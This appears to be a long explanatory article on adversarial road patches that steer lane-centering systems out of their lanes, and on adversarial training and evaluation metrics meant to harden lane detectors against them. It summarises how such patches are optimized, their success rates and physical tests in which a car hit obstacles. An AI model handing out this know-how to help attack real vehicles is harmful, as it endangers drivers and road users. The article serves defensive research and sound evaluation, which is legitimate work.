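# Training lane detectors to resist adversarial road patches

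## Lane detectors and the road patches that mislead them

A lane detector is a neural network that takes a road image and returns the positions of lane lines. Its main use in ordinary cars is automated lane centering, which steers the car along the middle of the detected lane while a human driver watches and stays ready to take over. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo have sold cars with this feature.

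Image networks are known to make large errors when a picture is altered in carefully computed ways, even if a person would hardly care about the changes. A road patch puts such a change on the road itself. It is a bounded area of road surface with a pattern optimized to mislead a lane detector. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) showed that a patch resembling dirty asphalt could make a simulated car leave its lane in under a second. A detector might learn to ignore such patterns if its training images contained them.

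### What goes in and what comes out

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the detector as a function with adjustable weights that takes an image and outputs a set of lane positions. Training picks the weights that minimize the average loss over a labelled dataset, where the loss increases with the mismatch between predicted and labelled positions. Training for robustness mostly keeps this method but changes the images over which the loss is averaged.

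OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. The version that Sato and colleagues attacked takes a 512-by-256-pixel image and some memory of the previous frame. It returns 1,155 numbers, which describe the left lane line, the right lane line and a suggested driving path at one-metre intervals ahead of the car, with scores for how certain each value is.

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) sorts lane detectors into four designs by how they represent a line. Pixel segmentation labels every pixel as lane line or background, and a later step turns the labelled pixels into curves. Row-wise classification picks the position in each row of the image most likely to hold a given line. Anchor-based detectors start from preset straight lines and predict how far to the side of them the real line lies at each height.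 Curve-fitting detectors return the coefficients of a curve directly, for example a, b, c and d in x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, where y is the height in the image and x the sideways position. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a fifth, which finds scattered points along the lines and then groups them.

Speed explains much of this variety. Segmentation uses most of its computation on background pixels. Sato and Chen cite 75 frames per second for one segmentation network and more than 300 for a row-wise one, which is less accurate by under one percentage point. Curve fitting is light enough to run on a phone-like device, but because most training roads are straight, it has a bias toward straight lines that matters under attack.

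### From lines to steering

Lane centering uses the detected lines to compute a desired path, typically midway between the left and right lines. A controller then calculates the steering angle that best follows this path, given the car's speed and physical limits. Finally, the car turns its wheels at a limited rate. In the setup of Sato and colleagues, OpenPilot could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds.

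Because the detector processes 20 frames a second, the cap on the steering rate lets the steering angle change by only 1.25 degrees between frames. If a single misread frame made the controller command a steering angle of 90 degrees, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour would shift sideways by about 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived. One bad frame is therefore harmless, so a patch has to mislead the detector in frame after frame, while the car is already drifting and the camera sees the pattern from a new position each time.

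According to comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.9.7*, OpenPilot's network has predicted the desired curvature of the drive directly since version 0.9.6. The attack results from 2020 and 2021 concern the older design, in which detected lane lines determined the steering, so the percentages may not carry over to current devices.

### Attacks, and two ways of retraining

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the error would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Sato and colleagues assume this level of access, which is fair for a security test because an attacker can buy the same car model and reverse engineer it, and OpenPilot's code is public.

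A transfer attack needs less access to the target network, because the attacker optimizes a patch on one network and tries it on another. Sato and Chen tested this with four public detectors, one per design, which they connected to OpenPilot's steering code and ran on 20 recorded highway drives. They counted a deviation to either side as a success, and patches succeeded in 48 to 95% of cases on networks they had not been optimized for. The rate was lowest for patches optimized on the row-wise detector and tried on the curve-fitting one, and highest for patches optimized on the curve-fitting detector and tried on the anchor-based one.

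White-box patches, made with access to the network's weights, pushed the car to the intended side in 75 to 78% of cases for three of the detectors and in 48% for the curve-fitting one. When the attacker could only query the network and had to estimate its gradients, the success rate fell to 25 to 53%. But all four detectors had been trained on a different dataset, and even without an attack the simulated car strayed too far from the human driver's path in 5 to 30% of drives. The curve-fitting detector had the lowest rate here too. Sato and Chen suspect that its preference for straight lines helped it because the highways were mostly straight, so it may be less robust than these results suggest.

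In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs and re-optimizes the attack against the defended system. Replaying an old patch against a retrained detector is in effect only a transfer attack from the old network to the new one, because retraining changes the weights the patch was computed for. If the patch fails, the detector may have become robust, or the patch may have failed just because the weights changed. Researchers can tell which only by optimizing a new patch against the retrained detector.

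The two broad approaches to retraining both alter the training images and keep the correct lane labels. Augmentation alters images by a fixed or random rule, such as pasting a dark blotch somewhere in the lane, regardless of what the network currently gets wrong. Adversarial training uses an attack algorithm to find an alteration that raises the current network's error. A common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the loss gradient and brings the change back within its permitted limits. The network then learns from the altered image, its weights shift, and the algorithm attacks the new weights. This takes more computing time than augmentation because every training image needs several extra passes through the network, but it trains the network on its actual weak spots. A hardened detector is a lane detector trained in either way.

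### The Dirty Road Patch study

*Dirty Road Can Attack* is the founding study of patches of this kind. Tencent had earlier fooled a Tesla with stickers that imitated lane lines on a road that had none. Sato and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on properly marked roads, where lane centering is supposed to work, and that succeeded before an attentive driver could react. A preliminary paper, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which tested three scenarios, had already reported lane departures after 0.9 to 1.3 seconds.

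The pattern had to look like dirt, so the optimizer could only lighten an asphalt-colored base in shades of gray, and no stain could be as bright as the lane paint. In the main tests, it could alter at most half of the patch's pixels. Where the patch covered a real lane line, the researchers drew the line back on top. These rules were meant for stealth, but they also help a defender because the true lane stays visible, so the correct label for a patched image is the same as for the clean one.

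Once a car starts to drift, its camera captures different images from those in a recorded video, so optimizing such a pattern against the unmodified recording would not work well. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the drift with a simple model of vehicle motion and repeatedly warped the recorded frames to match during the optimization. To test how much this helped, they also built a simpler attack that optimized the patch for random positions and angles within a single frame. With patches 36 metres long, the full method succeeded in 100% of scenarios and the simpler one in 50%. At 12 metres, the success rates were 66% and 0%.

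That gap matters for adversarial training, which constantly needs new attacks. According to the paper, generating one typically takes thousands of optimization steps. Training on an attack that takes less computation, such as the single-frame version, would be faster, but a detector that resists it may still be vulnerable to the more computationally intensive attack.

For the main test, the researchers took 40 ten-second clips from comma2k19, a dataset of human driving in California, half from highways and half from local roads. They attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, and ran the resulting 80 scenarios on OpenPilot v0.7.0, from December 2019. An attack counted as successful if the car moved 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, their figure for average driver reaction time. The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of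 scenarios, and two stronger ones succeeded in all of them. Each pattern took about 0.9 seconds on average to succeed. However, the patches were large, at 24 to 36 metres long and 5.4 metres wide, which is wider than a standard American highway lane.

Older OpenPilot versions with different network designs were also vulnerable. Patches optimized for each version succeeded 90% of the time on v0.6.6 and 100% of the time on v0.5.9. Patches moved between the three versions without re-optimization worked 63% of the time on average.

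All of these figures come from digitally altered recordings, so the group added three kinds of test that get closer to a real road:

- They printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera device at them. The system asked for 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, against 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch.
- In a driving simulator, OpenPilot v0.6.6 hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every attacked run, from 18 different starting positions per scenario.
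- They drove a real Toyota Camry at about 28 miles per hour past cardboard boxes standing just outside the lane. It hit the boxes in all 10 attacked runs and in none of the 10 normal ones. Automatic emergency braking never triggered.

In the last test, the researchers replaced the detector's live output with a false one taken from the simulator, with no patch on the road. There is some evidence for each step from printed pattern to collision, but nobody in this study drove a full-size car over a full-size patch, which the researchers list among their limitations. Later work gives some reason for caution about this missing step. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause a wrong detection that leads to unsafe driving, and it too sets the false outputs directly in its own experiments.

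*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), however, reports that a car with comma.ai's Comma 3X device left its lane in a real-world test. An optimized shadow caused this, not a patch, so the result confirms the general danger to lane centering more than the 2020 success rates. Those rates are solid evidence about one 2019 system on warped recordings, but weaker evidence about Tesla's or GM's systems, which the 2020 researchers could not test.

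### Five filters that need no retraining

Before anyone retrains a network, it makes sense to try something cheaper. Sato and colleagues tested five existing defenses that clean up the image before it reaches the detector and leave the weights alone:

- JPEG compression, at six quality settings, discards fine detail.
- Bit-depth reduction cuts the number of brightness levels per color, in steps from 7 bits down to 2.
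- Gaussian noise adds random variation to every pixel, in the hope of drowning out the attack.
- Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, from 5 to 20 pixels across.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, should rebuild only what it knows from normal driving images.

The researchers varied each filter's strength and measured how often the attack succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane without an attack. Every filter lowered attack success at some setting, but also made normal driving worse when it did. At settings where the car always stayed in its lane without an attack, the attack still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time.

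Sato and colleagues attribute this clear negative result to the filters having been built for digital noise too faint for a person to see, while a road patch consists of visible stains. Another problem is probably that the stains, like lane lines, are light marks on dark asphalt, so a filter strong enough to wipe them out will tend to damage the lines too. Sato and colleagues also don't describe re-optimizing the patches against each filter. If they used the ordinary patches, the filters failed against an attack that wasn't designed to beat them, and an adaptive attacker could only have done better.

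The paper considers extra sensors and detailed maps as alternatives. Laser scanners can detect lane paint by its reflection, but at the time they cost around $4,000 or more per car, and a map of every lane needs constant upkeep. Neither was common in cars with lane centering, so the remaining option is to strengthen the detector itself. The paper concludes that the field needs either adversarial training adapted to lane detection or a new defense designed for the task, and leaves both to future work.

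## Measuring what a defense gains and what it costs

Anyone who retrains a lane detector to resist patches has to measure how often the car now drives past a patch safely and how much worse it drives on roads without patches. Researchers use several metrics for this, and a defense can improve one of them while the driving gets worse.

### Scores for the lines

The usual scores compare detected lines with hand-labelled ones, one image at a time. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, trace them to the TuSimple challenge of 2017, a contest whose images and rules became the standard. The scorer checks each line at a set of fixed heights in the image, and a point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line:

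accuracy = correct points / all checked points

The F1 score works on whole lines. Under the TuSimple rules, a detected line is a true positive if its accuracy is above 0.85. Precision is the share of detected lines that are true positives, and recall is the share of real lines that the detector found:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Suppose a road has two real lines, and the detector returns both of them plus one that isn't there. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The F1 score is respectable even though the car may follow the false line.

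CULane, another common benchmark, matches lines differently. It treats each line as a strip several pixels wide and divides the area that the detected and true strips share by the total area they cover. *LanePerf* (2025) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold for this ratio and F1 as the most common lane metric. At the 30-pixel strip width Sato and Chen give, a vertical line shifted sideways by 10 pixels fails, because the strips share 20 pixels of the 40 they cover together.

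OpenLane, a 3D lane dataset, is much more lenient. According to He and colleagues, a detected line passes if 75% of its points lie within 1.5 metres of the true ones. A car in the middle of a 3.6-metre highway lane touches the lane line after moving 0.735 metres, so a line could pass and still be wrong enough to steer the car out of its lane.

### Scores for the drive

Lateral deviation measures what the car does with the detected lines. Sato and Chen define it as the largest distance from the lane center during a drive:

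D = max |L(t) − C(t)|, over all times t from 0 to T

Here L(t) is the car's sideways position, C(t) is the position of the lane center, and T is one second in the tests. Computing the score requires a simulated drive, not just single images.

Sato and colleagues measured deviation from a different baseline, the path that the same car takes without the patch. This makes sense for testing an attack, since human drivers don't hold the exact center either, but it can make a defense look better than it is. If a filter or a round of retraining damages the detector so badly that the car drifts left on a clean road, the car will probably drift left over the patch as well. The two paths then stay close together, and the attack counts as a failure. If the patch-free runs in their filter tests also used the filter, part of the drop in attack success may reflect damage to the detector rather than resistance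 to the patch.

Two rates summarize many such drives:

attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attack reaches its goal / attacked runs counted

benign-case success rate = runs without an attack in which the car stays in its lane / all runs without an attack

Sato and Chen's 2021 study found a benign failure rate of 5 to 30%. This rate measures nearly the opposite of the second rate, with a limit of 0.735 metres from the human driver's path. Sato and Chen acknowledge that some of these failures aren't the detector's fault, because the human may have driven off-center or the motion model may be inaccurate.

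### Where lines and driving disagree

Sato and Chen hand-labelled the lane lines in 100 one-second clips from comma2k19 to compare the two kinds of score on the same images. They optimized a patch for each combination of clip and detector design, with four designs in all. Half the patches were optimized to push the car left and half to push it right, and OpenPilot's controller did the steering.

| Detector design | F1, no attack | Deviation, no attack | F1, attacked | Deviation, attacked |
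|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel segmentation | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| Row-wise classification | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| Curve fitting | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| Anchor-based | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

On clean roads, the four detectors' F1 scores range from 0.50 to 0.84, but the car's position differs by no more than 3 centimetres from one detector to another. Under attack, the curve-fitting detector has the lowest F1 but the smallest deviation. The anchor-based detector has almost the same F1, but the car drifts nearly twice as far.

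The 20-pixel rule explains some of this. In the example images, the curve-fitting detector's lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones but missed them by too many pixels, whereas the segmentation detector's lines matched at more points but bent sharply elsewhere. A car can follow parallel lines that are slightly off. It also depends far more on the nearest few metres of road than on distant points, and more on its own lane's two lines than on the next lane's, but accuracy weights them all equally. Looser thresholds didn't help. With a 50-pixel tolerance and a cutoff of 0.65, three of the detectors had an attacked F1 of 0.76 or 0.77, though their deviations ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 metres.

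The 2021 study found a similar reversal. When the attacker drew a single line on the road, the anchor-based detector kept the highest F1 of the four detectors, at 63%, but the car went to the attacker's intended side in 90% of drives. With the curve-fitting detector, F1 was 43% and the attack succeeded in 30% of drives. The F1 scores came from TuSimple images and the drives from comma2k19, so a change of camera and scenery could explain part of the mismatch, a problem the 2022 comparison doesn't have.

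On clean roads, accuracy and F1 correlate with lateral deviation at −0.55 to −0.65 for each detector. Since a smaller deviation is better, clips with better scores tended to have better driving. Sato and Chen misread the minus sign as a conflict and warn that better scores may have made driving worse. Under attack, the correlations shrink to between −0.28 and 0.08, and only three of the eight are statistically significant. For a given detector, F1 is therefore a fair measure of how much a defense harms driving on ordinary roads, but a poor measure of how much it helps over a patch.

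The closest thing to a defense test in the paper is a side experiment. All four detectors had been trained on TuSimple images, so Sato and Chen trained them further on 100 other comma2k19 scenarios and repeated the attacks. The curve-fitting detector's F1 under attack rose from 0.13 to 0.33, but its deviation under attack worsened from 0.38 to 0.54 metres. Judged by F1 alone, the extra training would have looked like a successful defense. The other three detectors changed little, and the ranking by F1 after the extra training roughly matched the ranking by deviation, so the two scores don't always disagree, but nobody can know in advance when they will.

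Simulated drives take too much computing to repeat throughout training, so Sato and Chen also propose a score that takes less. The controller steers by the detector's output for one frame, then follows the true lane center for a few more. The score is the largest deviation divided by the number of frames. Under attack, it correlates at 0.93 to 0.97 with the lateral deviation over a full simulated drive. Part of that correlation probably arises because the attacked frames come from drives in which the car had already drifted. Sato and Chen suggest that future work could add a differentiable version to the training loss, which would train the detector to keep the car centered as well as to match labels.

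### What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a success. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested OpenPilot in a simulator using the local-road limit from Sato and colleagues, a deviation of 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. A highway drive that ends half a metre off course would count as a successful attack under that limit but not under the 0.735-metre highway limit. They also gave one result as a share of frames rather than drives, and for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, they counted the cases in which the car stopped.

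The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In *WIP*, a workshop version of their 2021 study, Sato and Chen distinguish a targeted goal, where the car must leave its lane on the side the attacker chose, from an untargeted one, where either side counts. Counting both sides raises the success rate of the white-box patches from 78 to 98% against the segmentation detector and from 48 to 78% against the curve-fitting one. This difference of 20 to 30 percentage points is as large as the best improvement that could be expected from many defenses.

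*Highway Hijackers* (Blazevic, Toch and Basic) used a broader definition in the MetaDrive simulator. An attack succeeded if the car left the road, or if the system found fewer than two lanes in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps (0.4 seconds). Runs lasted up to 10 seconds, so the attack also had more time to work. The simulated car brakes when it has no lanes to follow, and with one detector, every successful attack left it standing in the middle of its lane. The success rate for that detector was 98%, with an average deviation of 0.00 metres.

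A fair report counts stops and swerves separately. A car that stops on a highway because its system finds no lanes may be hit from behind, but the system can at least warn the driver. When the system detects a false lane and steers the car out of its own, nothing triggers a warning. If a defense turns swerves into stops, lateral deviation alone would make it look perfect, even though the broad success rate would show no benefit.

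### The changing denominator

Blazevic and colleagues count a scenario only if the car completes it without an attack. This is sensible for a single detector, because a run in which the car leaves the road even without a patch can't show the patch's effect. But when the rule is applied to a detector before and after hardening, the set of counted runs changes.

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector is tested on 100 routes, first without a patch and then with one. It fails with the patch on every route that it fails without one.

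| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs that succeed | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, runs the attack defeats | 60 | 18 |
| Attack success rate | 67% | 30% |
| Runs that survive the attack | 30 | 42 |

The attack success rate fell by 37 points, but the car completes only 12 more routes out of 100 when the patch is present, and it now fails on 30 routes that it used to complete on a clean road. Most of the apparent gain comes from routes that the hardened detector can't drive at all, which the attack success rate excludes.

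Whether the defense is worth using depends on how common patches are. If a fraction p of drives encounter a patch, the original detector completes 90 − 60p routes out of 100 and the hardened one completes 60 − 18p. The hardened detector completes more routes only when p is above 71%. Patches are not that common on any public road, so this defense would cause far more failures than it prevented, even though it more than halves the attack success rate.

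Dividing by the same 100 routes before and after training fixes this. Survival under attack then rises from 30% to 42%, success on clean roads falls from 90% to 60%, and a drop in one figure cannot raise the other.

### Sampling error

Simulated drives are slow to produce, so most studies have few of them. If an attack succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13 to 29%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion p measured in n runs:

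(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The driving tests in Sato and Chen's 2021 study had 40 attacked runs per detector. The reported 78% is 31 runs, with a confidence interval of about 62 to 88%, and the 48% is 19 runs, with an interval of about 33 to 63%. The curve-fitting detector therefore probably resisted better than the segmentation one, but the difference between 75% and 78% is a single run. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the 40 runs came from 20 drives, each attacked once to the left and once to the right, and two runs on the same stretch of road are not independent.

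Perfect results are uncertain too. If no attack succeeds in 10 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%, and after 80 runs without a success it could be nearly 5%. In the invented example, if the before and after runs are treated as separate samples, the interval is about −1 to +25 for the 12 extra survivors and about 19 to 41 for the 30 lost clean runs. Only the first interval includes zero, so the harm is clear but the benefit could be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 290 runs of each detector to reliably tell an attack success rate of 30% from one of 20%.

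When both detectors are tested on the same routes, a table showing which routes changed outcome compares them more precisely than two separate percentages. Raw counts also make mistakes easier to find. In the 2021 results, the attack that could only query the row-wise detector reached the targeted goal in 50% of cases and the untargeted goal in 48%. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so either a figure is wrong or the two come from different runs.

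### The least a defense study should report

A reader can judge a hardened detector only if the study gives these figures for the detector before and after hardening:

- F1 or accuracy on ordinary test images, and the benign-case success rate on simulated drives.
- The attack's goal in full: the distance, the time limit, whether either side counts and whether a stopped car counts.
- The number of routes that succeed without the patch and the number that succeed with it, both out of all routes tested.
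- Lateral deviation in metres from the lane center, with stops and runs without detected lanes counted separately.
- The number of separate drives, patches and training runs behind each percentage, with an interval.
- The results for old patches and, separately,

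## Adversarial training with small changes to the whole image

In most research on adversarial training, the attacker can change every pixel of an image, but only slightly. A road patch changes one area a great deal and leaves most of the image alone. Training against small changes is still relevant because training against patches reuses its procedure, and engineers at General Motors and DENSO have tried forms of small-change training on road images.

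### The objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss. The change δ is added to the image pixel by pixel, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for one image and the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these worst-case images.

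The result of the training depends heavily on S, the set of allowed changes. S is usually defined by an L∞ bound, which means that no color value may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, each value can move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which a person will hardly notice.

If a network's loss on an image stays low for every δ in S, no attack within S can fool it on that image, including attacks not yet invented. This is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it covers only the changes in S, which do not include a dark stain on the road.

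### Many small steps

For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Projected gradient descent approximates it:

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the limits.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by a small step α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. Cut any value of δ that has gone past −ε or ε back to the limit.
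5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the network's weights on x + δ with the original label.

Steps 3 and 4 together are:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient), −ε, ε)

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step changes a pixel with weak influence as much as one with strong influence. With a step size of α = 2/255 and a limit of ε = 8/255, the change to a pixel can grow from zero to the limit in four steps. Further steps let the attack change direction, which helps because the gradient changes as the image does.

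PGD could settle on a weak attack and miss a much stronger one. Mądry and colleagues checked this on image classification networks by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better, although they admit that isolated worse cases could exist. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

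Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate in *Fast is better than free* that adversarial training with N attack steps takes about N times as long as standard training. Ten steps would be hard to justify for a detector that already takes days to train.

### One step from a random start

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) saves computation by taking one large step, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Networks trained this way had a reputation for failing against PGD, and Wong and colleagues traced much of the failure to starting from the unmodified image. They instead start from a random δ between −ε and ε, take a single step of about 1.25ε, and clip the result to the same range. One backward pass through the network finds the change and another updates the weights, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about as much computation as two standard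 ones.

Their CIFAR-10 results show how fragile the fix is. All rows use ε = 8/255 and the same set of general speedups.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
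| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The networks in the rows with 0.00% learned to handle only the images that one-step attacks produce. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy does not reveal it, since the worst network in the table has the best clean score.

A random start doesn't permanently solve the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 it delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that it stops working at larger ε and offers a simple explanation. A single gradient step relies on the loss rising in a straight line, which is closer to true for smaller changes, and starting from a random point makes the final change smaller on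 average. Researchers have since proposed several other fixes, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that they don't adequately explain the collapse.

One-step training is a risky way to save time when training against road patches. The changes inside a patch are many times larger than 8/255, so the straight-line assumption will be much less accurate there.

### A penalty for changing the answer

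The methods so far train only on altered images, which can lower accuracy on clean ones. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), splits the loss in two:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on the original image x. The second penalizes the difference between the network's output on x and its output on x′, the altered image within the allowed limits for which that difference is largest. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

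KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a pixel with lane probability p on the original image and q on the altered one, it is:

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. If it stays at 0.9, the penalty is zero, even if the pixel is really asphalt, because the second term measures only how much the prediction changes. Only the first term compares the prediction with the label.

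A few PGD steps again find the maximum, this time on the KL term, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The steps start from x plus a small random change, because at x itself the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

### The General Motors experiment

Little of this literature covers lane detection. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and treats lane detection as a part of object detection. Its summary table lists 29 attacks on camera-based perception. Two of them used comma2k19 footage, including the Dirty Road attack. The main direct evidence on training against small changes to the whole image comes from *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model* (Bond and Lingg, 2022).

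Their detector has two branches, each with its own ResNet-101 backbone, a standard 101-layer image network. One branch labels every pixel as lane line or background. The other gives each pixel a position in an abstract space, so that pixels of the same line are close together and pixels of different lines are far apart. The detector combines the two outputs to tell the lane lines apart.

Bond and Lingg used 3,626 labelled images from TuSimple: 3,082 for training, 181 for validation and 363 for testing. They compared standard training with two kinds of adversarial training. The first is one-step training with a random start. The second adds a TRADES term for the lane-or-background branch, which outputs probabilities and so suits a KL penalty. The branch that separates the lines gets only the one-step training.

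The combination differs slightly from standard TRADES because the TRADES term starts from the image already altered by the one-step attack and takes 10 more steps. It therefore compares two altered images, and the second can be up to 2ε away from the photograph. The weight β is 0.00002, but it multiplies a penalty summed over an output of 320 by 180 pixels. This is equivalent to a weight of about 1.15 on the per-pixel average, near the low end of the 1 to 10 that the TRADES developers recommend for classifiers.

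To test each finished network, they computed a new white-box attack against it, using 20 PGD steps of size 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.

The F-measure in the table is the F1 score for lane pixels. It is much stricter than TuSimple's score for whole lines, because a thin line that is off by a few pixels loses most of its overlap with the true line. The table also gives the symmetric best Dice score, which measures how well the separated lines overlap with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

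| Training | Epochs | F-measure, clean | Dice, clean | F-measure, attacked | Dice, attacked | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 7.28 |
| One-step | 140 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 27.01 |
| One-step + TRADES | 100 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 22.78 |

Under attack, the standard network found essentially no lane lines, while the hardened networks kept more than 80% of their clean F-measure. The Dice score counts the background as one more region, so the standard network's score of 0.21 doesn't mean that it found a fifth of the lines. Bond and Lingg note that a network that labels the whole image as one lane line still gets about 0.25.

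The table shows little benefit from TRADES. The abstract reports an F-measure of 0.49 under attack with TRADES, but the table lists that figure for the one-step network without it. The clearest benefit of TRADES was that the network reached its peak in fewer epochs. Against attacks stronger than 8/255, the one-step network without TRADES did slightly better.

Part of the difference in training time comes from the number of epochs. At 100 epochs each, the average times were about 9 hours for standard training, 20 hours for one-step training and 23 hours with TRADES. One-step training took about twice as long as standard training, as expected. The further increase with TRADES is surprisingly small, because ten extra attack steps per image should add far more than 15%. Either the steps took much less time than expected from the algorithm, or the runs didn't follow it exactly.

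### How far the result goes

Bond and Lingg scaled their images from −1 to 1 and give the limit as 8/255, without mentioning any conversion. The CIFAR-10 results use a scale from 0 to 1, on which 8/255 lets each color value change by 8 of 255 steps. Bond and Lingg probably applied the limit directly to their scaled images. If so, each value could change by only 4 steps, because their scale is twice as wide, and the attack was half as strong. The comparison between the three networks is still fair, because training and testing used the same limit.

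PGD had no particular target here. It only raised the loss, which typically made the standard network label the entire image as lane line. A lane-centering system would probably find no usable path in that output, whereas a road patch is meant to produce a believable one. A network that kept its loss low for every change within the limit would resist both kinds of failure, but an F-measure of 0.49 under attack still allows errors, and nobody connected these networks to a steering controller. F1 predicted lateral deviation poorly in Sato and Chen's attacks, so we can't infer from the table how far the car would have drifted.

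The steady clean score is the more surprising result, because adversarial training often makes image classifiers worse on ordinary pictures. Bond and Lingg think the size of the network relative to the 3,082 training images probably played a role. With so little data, the attacked images serve as extra training material and improve performance on clean images too. Confusingly, they say the network was likely to underfit, whereas a huge network trained on few images would normally overfit. Their own curves suggest overfitting, since the Dice score began to fall late in training, and they blame overfitting for the fall. Either way, their explanation depends on the dataset being small. A carmaker with millions of labelled frames has less need for extra training material and should not count on gaining robustness without losing accuracy on clean images.

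Bond and Lingg trained roughly 600 networks, chose the best one per method on 181 validation images, and reported a single test score for each, so some differences between scores may be noise. The drop in F-measure from 0.59 to 0.58 is too small to mean anything, and the rise in Dice from 0.82 to 0.85 could partly be luck, but the jump from 0.00 to 0.49 is too large to be luck. All the images come from the TuSimple dataset, so "ordinary roads" here means the highways in that dataset.

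Finally, they measured resistance to random noise. They made 160 noisy copies of an image and counted how many kept a Dice score above 90% of the clean image's score. A formula converts this share into a radius. For any image within that distance of the original, at least half of the noisy copies should still pass. The distance is measured in L2, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Both hardened networks did better than the standard one, and the one trained with TRADES did best. But with 160 copies and the noise level they used, the formula can't return a radius above about 0.2, even if every copy passes, and this is tiny compared with the change a road patch makes.

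### Training with intervals

In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) sought proof that no damaging change exists, whereas passing a PGD test shows only that one search found none. His network is simpler than a full lane detector. It takes a reduced grayscale road image and returns one number, the horizontal position of the lane center at a fixed height in the image.

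Cheng first builds a tolerance Δ into the loss, which is zero when the prediction is within Δ of the label and grows with the distance beyond Δ. When he labelled the same 1,280-pixel-wide image twice, the two lane centers often differed by 10 pixels, so penalizing the network for smaller errors makes little sense.

He then picks a layer near the end of the network and lets each of its inputs, the features that summarize the image, vary by up to κ. Interval arithmetic carries this variation through the rest of the network. A neuron's highest possible value is calculated by setting every input with a positive weight to the top of its range and every input with a negative weight to the bottom. The opposite choice gives the lowest value. At the output, this gives an interval from A to B that must contain every possible answer. The interval may be wider than necessary because the calculation ignores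 that some combinations of features never occur together.

The training loss for an image is the square of:

½ · (distance of A outside the tolerance + distance of B outside the tolerance)

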